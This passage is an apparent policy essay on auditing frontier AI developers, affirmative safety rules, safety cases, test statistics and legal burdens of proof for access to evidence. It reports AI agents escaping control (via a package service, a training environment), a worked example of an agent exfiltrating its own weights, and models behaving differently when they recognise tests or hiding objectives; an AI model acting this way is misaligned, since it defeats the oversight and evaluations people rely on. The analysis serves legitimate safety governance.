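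The researcher Ajeya Cotra shares part of this worry, although she considers the risks urgent. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Developers don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that the model learned to do well on them in training. She wants the evidence to be public, because nobody can develop safety standards from judgements they cannot examine.

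Her argument is a strong objection to treating an audit as a certificate of safety, but a weaker objection to auditing itself. An auditor can find out whether a company ran a promised test, how many escape attempts it left out of its reports and whether its board saw the results, without a theory of how AI systems might seize control. These are the questions a compliance audit handles best. Where the evidence calls for judgement, the auditor can give reasons and a level of confidence, as METR did when it called a crossing "plausible" rather than declaring a violation.

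The developer's rules should also settle in advance who loses when the evidence is ambiguous. For an early warning threshold, it makes sense to count doubt against the developer, because waiting for certainty would make the warning late. The consequence could be modest, such as extra tests or closer monitoring, so that a mistaken warning would not block a release.

Better standards would reduce the need for judgement, but it matters who writes them. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that external audits need credible standards and that industry-led standards lack credibility. Under the White House accord, each company is to set its own minimum internal standards, which is close to the arrangement they warn against. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks that evaluators' expertise and repeatable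 tests matter as well as access. Another team can check a documented test by repeating it, which it cannot do with an expert's impression.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

In Illinois and under the White House accord, the developer hires the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. In a two-year experiment reported in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

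Illinois could copy most of this. A state office could assign auditors from an approved list, collect the fees from developers and have a second team re-examine a random sample of the files. The main difficulty is that very few organisations can audit a frontier developer, so random assignment would offer little choice at first. Lenient auditors would also be much harder to catch than in pollution audits, where each reading has a right answer.

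METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest because it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by or at the direction of frontier company employees. But it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators are that they should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it. The second condition is hard to meet in full when the company supplies the models, laptops and desks.

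In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

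The criticism about social ties is fair, but a strict ban would shrink the already small pool of people with the necessary skills. METR disagreed with Anthropic in November, which is some evidence that it isn't merely a friendly reviewer. The criticism about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Anthropic could end METR's access, perhaps just when METR was about to find something serious.

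The Illinois Act would partly solve this because a developer cannot lawfully skip the annual audit, but the developer could still replace an auditor who asks awkward questions. US securities law already addresses this problem in financial audits. A listed company that changes its financial auditor must announce the change within days and disclose any recent disagreements over accounting or the scope of the audit. The departing auditor must then state publicly whether it agrees with the company's account.

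## Proposals that developers show safety first

The Illinois Act lets an auditor check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but doesn't require the developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Some researchers want a stricter rule, called affirmative safety, that would require developers to present evidence that a powerful model's risk is acceptably low before building or releasing it. The developer would bear the burdens of both production and persuasion, even if no one had raised a doubt.

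### The argument for affirmative safety

In 2023, when outside testing of frontier models was new, some people in AI safety thought a company should be free to release any model in which testers found nothing wrong. Others objected that this put the whole burden of proof on a few small teams. Testers could easily miss a danger, especially if a model hid its capabilities, and they knew far less than the developer about the model's training. Some mistakes would also be permanent, since nobody can recall stolen weights or undo an epidemic that began with a model's instructions.

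Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, turned this argument into a proposal. A regulator would list the dangers that matter to society as a whole and set a maximum acceptable risk for each. The developer would then have to show that its activities kept the risk below that level. The paper gives examples, including these:

| Danger | Example of an acceptable risk |
|---|---|
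| AI-enabled biological weapons threaten global security | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI systems escape human control, with catastrophic results | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI causes widespread, significant increases in discrimination | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI concentrates power to an unprecedented degree | 1 in 1,000 |

The numbers are illustrative, and the paper doesn't attach them to a period or a number of models. If the first limit applied to each model separately, a developer that released ten models a year, all just under the limit, would create a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000.

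Wasil and colleagues borrow the approach from industries such as nuclear power, where a US reactor's designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. They also treat ignorance as a risk in itself, quoting the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Hot gas had eroded the seals on earlier flights without causing a disaster, but Feynman thought the erosion was a warning because the designers had not expected it. By the same reasoning, a developer that could not explain why its model sometimes evaded a restriction could not satisfy a regulator by pointing out that nobody had been hurt.

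The developer's evidence would include test results, which count for more when the tests are numerous, varied and close to real use. The developer could also show that it can use the model's internal activity to predict how the model will behave in new situations, or that the training method rules out certain behaviour. The regulator would assess the company as well as the model, and might ask how the company protects the weights, whether staff can raise concerns, and how quickly managers could shut down a dangerous experiment.

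### An example of a safety case

Developers could present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method comes from nuclear power and other hazardous industries. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites several attempts to adapt it to AI.

Suppose a developer wants a coding agent to work on its internal software for 90 days, and a regulator worries that the agent could send a copy of its own weights to an outside computer. A very short safety case might read:

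- **Claim:** the agent cannot send out a full copy of the weights within 90 days.
- **Argument:** the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, and the agent's machines can send out at most 2 gigabytes a day, or 180 gigabytes in total.
- **Evidence:** the network settings, a report by an outside team that tried and failed to exceed the limit, and records showing that the agent's account cannot change it.

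A critic can now challenge particular steps. They might ask whether the agent could compress the weights to a sixth of their size, which would fit within the limit, or whether there is another way out of the network, like the package service OpenAI's agents used to escape in July. The developer has to answer these questions, but it doesn't have to establish what the agent wants, which would be much harder.

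The example covers only one danger. The agent could still sabotage software inside the company, so the developer would need another argument for that danger. Someone would also have to check that the list of dangers was complete. A developer that writes its own safety case has a reason to leave out awkward facts. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge alongside formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. A regulator would therefore need its own experts, with access to the underlying records, to look for what the developer had left out.

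### Whether the rule is a ban under another name

Critics of the idea argued in 2023 that a rule requiring evidence of safety bans powerful models if nobody knows what evidence would show that they are safe. They said the rule's supporters should admit this.

The state of the science gave this objection some support. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) judged that methods for assessing the risks of general-purpose AI were too immature for good quantitative analysis. Ajeya Cotra still had similar doubts in 2026. A regulator that required developers to show a risk below 1 in 100,000 might therefore receive no applications, or applications with invented numbers.

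One answer is that the developer would have to provide evidence of safety, not proof. Affirmative safety allows risk below a set limit, and the regulator can also choose how confident it needs to be that the risk is below that limit. The rule therefore doesn't require the certainty that officials reportedly demanded for Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and it isn't impossible to satisfy by definition. The practical problem remains, because a limit is useful only if someone can tell whether a developer has met it.

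Some models are much easier to show safe than others. A model that cannot answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to help anyone build one, even if it is willing to help and its safeguards are weak. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that companies justify releases partly by putting upper limits like this on the risk, but warns that the tests that could establish such limits are running out. Once a model passes every available test of a dangerous skill, the developer can no longer argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous, and must instead show that the safeguards work or that the model will not misuse the skill.

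The rule would allow weaker models but might block the strongest ones, at least for some uses, until researchers found better evidence. For those models, critics are right that it would work as a temporary ban. Supporters can reasonably accept this if they think the dangers are grave enough, and a company whose product was waiting for better tests would have a strong reason to pay for them. The drawbacks would be greater if the rule applied only to careful companies or to one country, because less careful developers could then get ahead.

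A poor standard of evidence could also do lasting harm. If a law treated one set of tests as sufficient, a developer that passed them would have little legal reason to do more, even if the tests couldn't detect a model that was hiding its aims. It may be easier to train a model that doesn't deceive people than to catch one that does. A regulator should therefore be willing to accept evidence about the training process, and to stop accepting a test once researchers find that models can pass it dishonestly.

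### Thirty thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a regulator asks a developer to show that its model gives dangerous help in response to fewer than 1 in 10,000 hostile requests. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the developer needs enough tests that a model failing exactly once in 10,000 requests would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

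0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

The developer therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If the model fails once, the total rises to about 47,000. A failure rate limit of 1 in 100,000 would require about 300,000 tests without a failure. Computers can run short tests cheaply, but if an expert needed 15 minutes to judge each answer, grading 30,000 answers would take one person 7,500 hours, or roughly four years of work.

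The test can also reject models that meet the regulator's standard. A model that fails once in 30,000 requests is three times as safe as the regulator requires, yet it has only about a 37% chance of completing 30,000 tests without a failure. To have a 95% chance, a model would have to fail only about once in 580,000 requests. Developers would do better to run more tests and agree with the regulator in advance on how many failures are acceptable.

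Even a successful result is weak evidence about the chance of a disaster. If the public sent the model a million hostile requests, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 100 dangerous answers. To keep the total risk of a biological catastrophe below 1 in 100,000, each answer would need less than about a 1 in 10 million chance of leading to one. No test of the model can measure that chance, because it depends on who receives the answers and what else they need.

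Reactor meltdowns are too rare to measure directly, so nuclear engineers estimate how often each part fails and calculate how often all the protections would fail together. An AI developer could try the same method. Suppose the model wrongly answers 1 in 100 hostile requests, and a separate filter misses 1 in 100 of those answers. Together they let through 1 in 10,000 hostile requests, and the developer could support each 1-in-100 figure with only about 300 tests with no failures. But this works only if the filter does as well on requests that get past the model as it does on others. If the same trick also defeats the filter half the time, 1 in 200 hostile requests gets through.

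All these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Wasil and colleagues cite an early sign that it might not. In 2024, Anthropic hid a sentence about pizza toppings in a long collection of unrelated documents and asked Claude 3 Opus to find it. The model found it and added that the sentence might be there to test whether it was paying attention. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning showed awareness of being tested. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) criticises current oversight for relying on benchmarks that don't capture how models "perform for the test".

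Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Then only about 3,000 of the 30,000 tests are informative about its ordinary behaviour, and they support an upper limit of just 1 in 1,000 on how often it misbehaves. If it recognises every test, even a million clean results would be no evidence of how it behaves in use. The tester usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognises.

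Developers could support their safety claims with evidence from inside the model. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving a developer 100 models that behave identically in a set of tests, some of them trained to misbehave when they detect no oversight. The developer would have to identify the deceptive models from their internal activity alone. If it succeeded repeatedly on different kinds of deception, its assurances about its own model would be more credible. The paper, published in 2024, found no interpretability results strong enough to add much to a safety case. Auditors with access to weights and training data have since uncovered a deliberately planted hidden objective, but an objective that arose by accident might be hidden differently.

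### The burden that developers place on themselves

Some developers have accepted part of this burden without being legally required to. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models. The company's policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's tests could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 could do this, so the company tightened the security of the model's weights and added filters to block dangerous requests, even though it had not established that the model had this ability.

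Under a "cannot rule out" rule, uncertainty about a danger counts against the developer. The rule is easier to accept when it leads to extra protection rather than a ban on release. If OpenAI's framework had such a rule for autonomy, GPT-5.3-Codex would probably have needed the disputed safeguards.

The rule leaves open whether the safeguards are good enough. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers that publish safety frameworks name in advance the abilities that would create intolerable risk without "sufficient" safeguards. The companies' current frameworks differ on what counts as sufficient. OpenAI's requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model rated "high". Google DeepMind's calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that reaches one of its danger thresholds, and in September 2025 the company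 extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

Singhal (2026) describes two more recent versions in *The Conscience Fallacy*. Anthropic's July 2026 policy recommends, as an industry standard, a strong argument that models with a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. This is close to affirmative safety, although a recommendation to the industry is weaker than a promise about Anthropic's own models. Meta's October 2026 framework commits the company to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

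Singhal mainly criticizes the frameworks for letting each developer choose which dangers to consider, set the thresholds and decide whether its own precautions are sufficient. Engineering standards define safety as freedom from intolerable risk and leave society to decide what is tolerable, whereas the frameworks leave that decision to the company. The criticism is fair, because a company that has to persuade only itself can lower the standard whenever the evidence is inconvenient. It also identifies the largest difference between the frameworks and the proposal by Wasil and colleagues, in which a regulator sets the limit and judges the evidence.

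A company could also apply its framework honestly and still be wrong. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that commitments triggered by a model's abilities depend on accurate tests, and that such tests were not on track to fill the role people expected of them. A "cannot rule out" standard helps when the developer knows its tests are inconclusive, but not when a test wrongly shows that a model is weak.

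### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

In late 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers share some of these limits. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a common measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next word or word fragment in a text, which it learns to do in pretraining, the first stage of training. Lower scores are better. A tester records the probability the model gave to each correct answer, averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities to get the "loss", and raises *e* to that power. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 in 8 would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08, and a perplexity of 8.

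Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from this one process, so the score is a good basis for comparing developers. He published OpenAI's figures, although they would give competitors a clearer picture of its progress. He proposed that companies agree not to pass a given score until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone.

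On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, turned this into a broader policy. It proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improved. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. OpenAI argued that the rules had to be shared because cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. It said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training environment, and that the pause had hurt it competitively.

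The proposal would make developers produce evidence even if nobody suspected a problem, as the EU's chemical rules do at each tonnage threshold. But Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a brief commentary on OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) dismissed it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, but it accurately describes the post's legal effect. Until the companies agree on a numerical limit and on someone who can reject their evidence, each developer would still judge its own evidence.

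Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), in which he published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete scheme would have to address. Models go through a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Loss doesn't measure what they learn there, so it misses much of what makes them capable.

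A limit based on loss alone has a serious weakness, because a developer that reached it could stop pretraining and keep making its model more capable by other means without having to provide more evidence. The limit might even shift effort towards the stage in which models learn to act independently. A workable rule would need a second trigger based on what the finished model can do.

Outsiders would also need access to check the scores. A model's perplexity depends on the text, since a legal form is easier to predict than a poem. Every developer would therefore have to use the same text, without training on it. An auditor could keep the text secret and run the test on the developer's machines. The auditor would need output probabilities from an unfinished model that customers never see, but not a copy of the weights.

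In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed other figures that outside evaluators could monitor. They cover how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These are closer to Kaplan's main worry, that AI systems will improve themselves without human oversight, but they are harder to compare between companies because two companies could count the same research differently. They could serve as an additional trigger, but a developer would still need a safety case to show that it was ready to continue.

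### Making closed developers disprove reported harms

Singhal's paper, published in November, proposes a way to discourage secrecy without forbidding it. A developer that kept its methods secret would be legally responsible for every reported effect of its model unless it showed that the model had not caused the harm. A developer that registered its training and operating practices with a public authority would instead be judged against a recognised standard.

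The proposal would give developers a reason to keep records. If someone claimed that a chatbot had recommended a fatal dose of a drug, a developer with a complete log could show what it had said. A developer that had deleted the log would probably lose the dispute. But the proposal would also give developers a reason to store more of their customers' private conversations, and for longer.

The burden on closed developers is too heavy as written, because a report alone would trigger it. The EU's Product Liability Directive at least requires a plausible claim before a court orders disclosure. If a criminal used an unidentified chatbot to write a fraudulent email, the victim could report five closed developers, and each would have to prove that its model was not responsible, although at least four had nothing to do with it. Even good logs might not settle the matter, because the criminal might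 have used a false name or reworded the chatbot's answer.

A court could fix much of this by requiring some initial evidence, such as a saved conversation or anything showing that the criminal had an account with that developer. The lighter treatment of registered developers has a different problem, because it depends on a recognised standard for safe training and operation. If the developers wrote that standard themselves, they could register and avoid the heavier burden without showing that their models were safe.

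## Weighing the cost of access against the cost of a missed danger

Singhal would make a secretive developer disprove any reported harm, even if the report is flimsy. Most areas of law require the accuser to show something first, from almost nothing for a routine records demand to probable cause for a criminal search. Economists have tried to determine who should bear the burden by comparing what each rule costs with the mistakes it prevents.

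### Who can produce the evidence more cheaply

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, treat the burden of production as a way to save money. They imagine a lawsuit in which both sides know what the evidence shows and only the judge doesn't. The side with the burden presents the evidence if it is favourable and otherwise gives up. The other side presents nothing in either case, so the burden determines who pays. To keep the expected cost down, the court should make the plaintiff show that a wrong occurred when

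(chance that it occurred) × (plaintiff's cost of showing it) < (chance that it didn't) × (defendant's cost of showing that)

Hay and Spier suppose that people obey the law 90% of the time and that evidence costs the plaintiff 50% more than the defendant. The chance of wrongdoing times the plaintiff's cost is then 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, and the chance of lawful conduct times the defendant's cost is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, six times as much. The plaintiff should therefore have the burden unless the facts already known are more than six times as likely after wrongdoing as after lawful conduct. A surgical instrument left inside a patient passes that test because careful surgeons almost never leave one, but a failed operation may not, because careful surgeons have those too.

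In AI, the difference in costs can be much larger. If evidence costs an outsider more than nine times what it costs the developer, the developer should produce it, on the same 90% assumption, even when nobody has a particular reason for suspicion. The gap is probably that large when the dispute is over whether the developer ran a promised safety test, since a dated record can settle it. An outsider who alleges a jailbreak should produce evidence first, because one example is enough to prove the claim.

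This calculation minimises the cost of the dispute but leaves out how the rule affects behaviour before any dispute. Hay and Spier argue that, under their assumptions, a well-chosen legal standard makes people equally careful whoever has the burden. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, concludes instead that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, that party has the strongest incentive to behave well if the other party bears the burden. In AI disputes, the other party would usually be the auditor. But an auditor who can't see the records can't meet the burden, so Sanchirico's result, if it applies here, is a reason to grant access.

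### When silence is bad news

Outsiders would hardly need a right of access if a developer's silence always revealed what it was hiding. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, shows how silence can reveal information, using the example of a seller who knows how many apples are in a box and cannot lie about it. Customers know only that the box holds up to 100. If the seller promises at least six, they conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by disclosing the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for anyone who selectively reports facts to a decision-maker, such as a regulated company dealing with its regulator.

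Suppose ten developers have safety scores from 1 to 10, which only they know. If all stay silent, the public assumes the average, 5.5, so the developers with 6 or more publish their scores. The average of the rest is now 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 publish too, and this continues until only the worst developer is silent.

The result changes if each developer loses the equivalent of 2 points by publishing, because doing so gives away trade secrets. The process then stops with the bottom five still silent. The developer with a 5 would end up with 3 by publishing, which is what the public already assumes about a silent developer. Silence is still a bad sign, but a much weaker one. If a confidential inspection cut the loss to half a point, only the bottom two would stay silent. A developer that refuses even a confidential inspection therefore gives outsiders more reason to worry than one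 that only refuses to publish.

The argument also fails if outsiders don't know whether the developer has the information. A company that never logged a test looks the same from outside as one that is hiding the log, and Milgrom's result holds only if the decision-maker can detect withholding. The decision-maker must also be able to respond. Grossman's customers can pay less for a suspicious box, but someone harmed by a hacker using an AI model may never have been the developer's customer, and so may have no such penalty to impose. The law can supply one through an adverse inference.

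Even truthful reports can be flattering. In a second version of Milgrom's game, the decision-maker has time to consider only a few facts, and the other side picks the most favourable ones. A sensible decision-maker then assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. If a developer ran 100 comparable tests and described ten in its system card, readers who know the total should assume that none of the other 90 results was better than the worst of those ten.

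When quality is too hard to verify, Grossman looks at warranties instead, because customers are suspicious of a seller who offers only a partial guarantee. A developer's promise to pay for damage could work the same way for ordinary failures. But no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so a promise to do so would prove little.

### How convincing the evidence should be

Kaplow (2012) argues in *Burden of Proof* that the usual standards of proof, such as "more likely than not", are poorly justified. A doctor deciding on surgery should consider how much the operation would help a sick patient and hurt a healthy one, not only whether the patient is more than 50% likely to be ill. In law, a lower standard deters more harmful conduct but also discourages harmless conduct by people who fear a mistaken verdict. Kaplow concludes that the standard should be low where the harm is extreme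 and the rule would discourage little useful activity, and high where the reverse is true.

Kaplow analyses decisions about future conduct, such as drug approvals, separately because officials are choosing what to allow rather than whom to punish. In a simplified version for AI, suppose a model brings its users a benefit *b* whether or not it is dangerous, and a dangerous model also does harm *h*. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, officials should block it when *p* × *h* > *b*. If the harm would be 100 times the benefit, they should block the model when the chance of danger is above 1%. This low threshold assumes that officials must decide at once. Usually they can investigate first, which is less burdensome than a ban.

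### A threshold for deeper access

*Multistage Adjudication*, a later article by Kaplow (2013), is about the decision to investigate further. American plaintiffs generally need a "plausible" claim before they can demand a defendant's documents, but some need the documents to make the claim plausible. The Supreme Court has denied that plausibility is a matter of probability, yet it requires more than a "sheer possibility". Kaplow thinks a sensible test can't avoid probabilities, and compares investigating further to drilling a test well for oil. He argues that officials regulating future conduct should go on to the next stage if the harm that stage is likely to prevent exceeds its costs, including the loss from mistakenly stopping harmless activity.

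If mistaken decisions are left aside for now, deeper access to an AI developer's evidence is worth ordering when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the suspicion is true, *d* is the chance that access would reveal the danger if it is real, *L* is the harm avoided by finding it, and *C* is the cost of access to everyone affected. The lowest *p* that justifies access is therefore *C* / (*d* × *L*). The figures in this table are invented, with *L* set at $100 million.

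| Access | *C* | *d* | Lowest *p* that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | $0.5 million | 0.6 | about 0.8% |
| A copy of the weights | $12 million | 0.8 | 15% |
| Secure inspection of the weights on site | $3 million | 0.8 | 3.75% |

Most of the cost of copying the weights comes from the risk of theft. For example, the $12 million could be $2 million for experts and computing, plus $10 million for a 2% chance that a thief takes the model and does $500 million of damage. If secure on-site inspection cuts the chance of theft to 0.2%, the cost of that risk falls to $1 million and the total to $3 million.

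The suspicion required should therefore rise with the burden each step imposes, which roughly matches the existing legal scale. A 5% suspicion would justify opening the logs and inspecting the weights on site, but not taking a copy. Safer inspection methods lower the suspicion required without exposing the developer or the public to more risk.

The 15% threshold is still too low, because it compares copying the weights with doing nothing. Suppose on-site inspection is less thorough than copying, with a *d* of 0.6. A copy then adds 0.2 to the chance of finding the danger and $9 million to the cost, so officials should prefer it only if *p* exceeds 9 / (0.2 × 100), or 45%. The same reasoning supports the EU rule that authorities must try other methods before demanding a high-risk system's source code.

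Officials can also search the logs first to decide whether a more burdensome on-site inspection is worthwhile. Suppose they begin with a 1.5% suspicion, which is enough to open the logs. The logs contain a warning sign in 60% of cases where the suspicion is true and 5% of cases where it is false. If officials find the sign, the suspicion rises to about 15%, four times the level required for an on-site inspection. If they don't, it falls to about 0.6%, which is too low to justify another log search.

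Kaplow warns that later stages of a lawsuit needn't always require stronger evidence, because the parties have already spent much of the money. With AI models, though, the riskiest step may come last, since the weights are exposed to theft only when someone gets access to them.

The formula also shows when officials need no specific suspicion to justify a search. If one frontier model in 50 had a hidden danger of this size, *p* would be 2% before anyone complained, and searching every developer's logs would be worth the cost. Scheduled audits make sense when the danger is common enough or the evidence is cheap enough to examine.

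### Where the formula can mislead

Access can lead officials to the wrong decision. If opening a safe model's logs carried a 1% chance that officials would mistakenly block it, and the mistake cost $20 million, the threshold for logs would rise from 0.8% to about 1.2%. The increase would be larger for a regulator with little expertise or a grudge against the company.

People will probably argue most about *L*, because nobody has a reliable figure for the harm of an AI catastrophe. Kaplow acknowledges that the quantities in such an analysis are hard to establish. Whoever chooses *L* can largely decide whether officials may open the logs. If *L* is $1 million, officials need a suspicion of 83% to open them, and nothing could justify copying the weights. If *L* is $10 billion, the threshold for logs falls below 0.01%.

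The threshold for copying the weights is less sensitive to *L*, because the theft of a more dangerous model would also do more harm. If the missed danger and the theft would both do 100 times as much harm, the cost of a copy rises to about $1 billion and the threshold falls only from 15% to 12.5%. The threshold for on-site inspection falls by about two-thirds, from 3.75% to about 1.3%. If a regulator argues that a model is too dangerous to leave unexamined, that danger is also a reason not to copy the weights.

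In an article about discovery, Moss (2009) objects that courts cannot compare the value of evidence with its cost before anyone has gathered it. Parties with weak cases can claim to have strong ones, so courts have to treat all cases of a similar type alike. An official who announced that a suspicion was 3.6% likely to be true would deserve the same scepticism. A legislature could more realistically use rough estimates once, to set a verbal standard for each kind of evidence, than make officials calculate a probability for every request.

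Rivals may also raise suspicions to impose costs on a developer. Hay and Spier point out that a lawsuit isn't necessarily strong evidence of wrongdoing, since the plaintiff may be hoping for a settlement. Suppose one model in 100 has a certain flaw, and honest outsiders report half of the flawed models and 2% of the sound ones. A reported model then has about a 20% chance of being flawed. If rivals also report 30% of all models at random, that chance falls to about 2%, which is enough to justify opening the logs but not inspecting the weights. Officials can make reports informative again by requiring evidence they can reproduce, such as a working jailbreak. In the Fable 5 dispute, outsiders couldn't judge whether competition had influenced the five unnamed companies that called the administration.

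A developer can make access harder to justify by keeping poor records. If missing logs cut *d* from 0.6 to 0.1, the threshold for searching the remaining records rises from 0.8% to 5%, and the developer benefits from its own negligence. Chemical companies had a similar reason to avoid testing their products under the 1976 Act. A law can remove this benefit by requiring developers to keep specified logs and drawing an adverse inference when one is missing, much as a presumption of non-compliance does in a bias audit. Outsiders would then know that the developer should have the log, so they could infer more from its silence.

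Requests that are each justified can still be excessive together. At $500,000 each, 40 log searches a year would cost $20 million. If every copy of the weights carries an independent 2% risk of theft, the chance that at least one of ten copies is stolen is about 18%. Later requests are also often less useful, because a second team using the same methods on the same logs will mostly find what the first team found. The IRS must show that it doesn't already have the records it demands, and AI regulators could similarly be required to check one another's findings before making a new request. A fixed limit on the number of requests would be a worse solution, because a developer could use it up by inviting friendly auditors.
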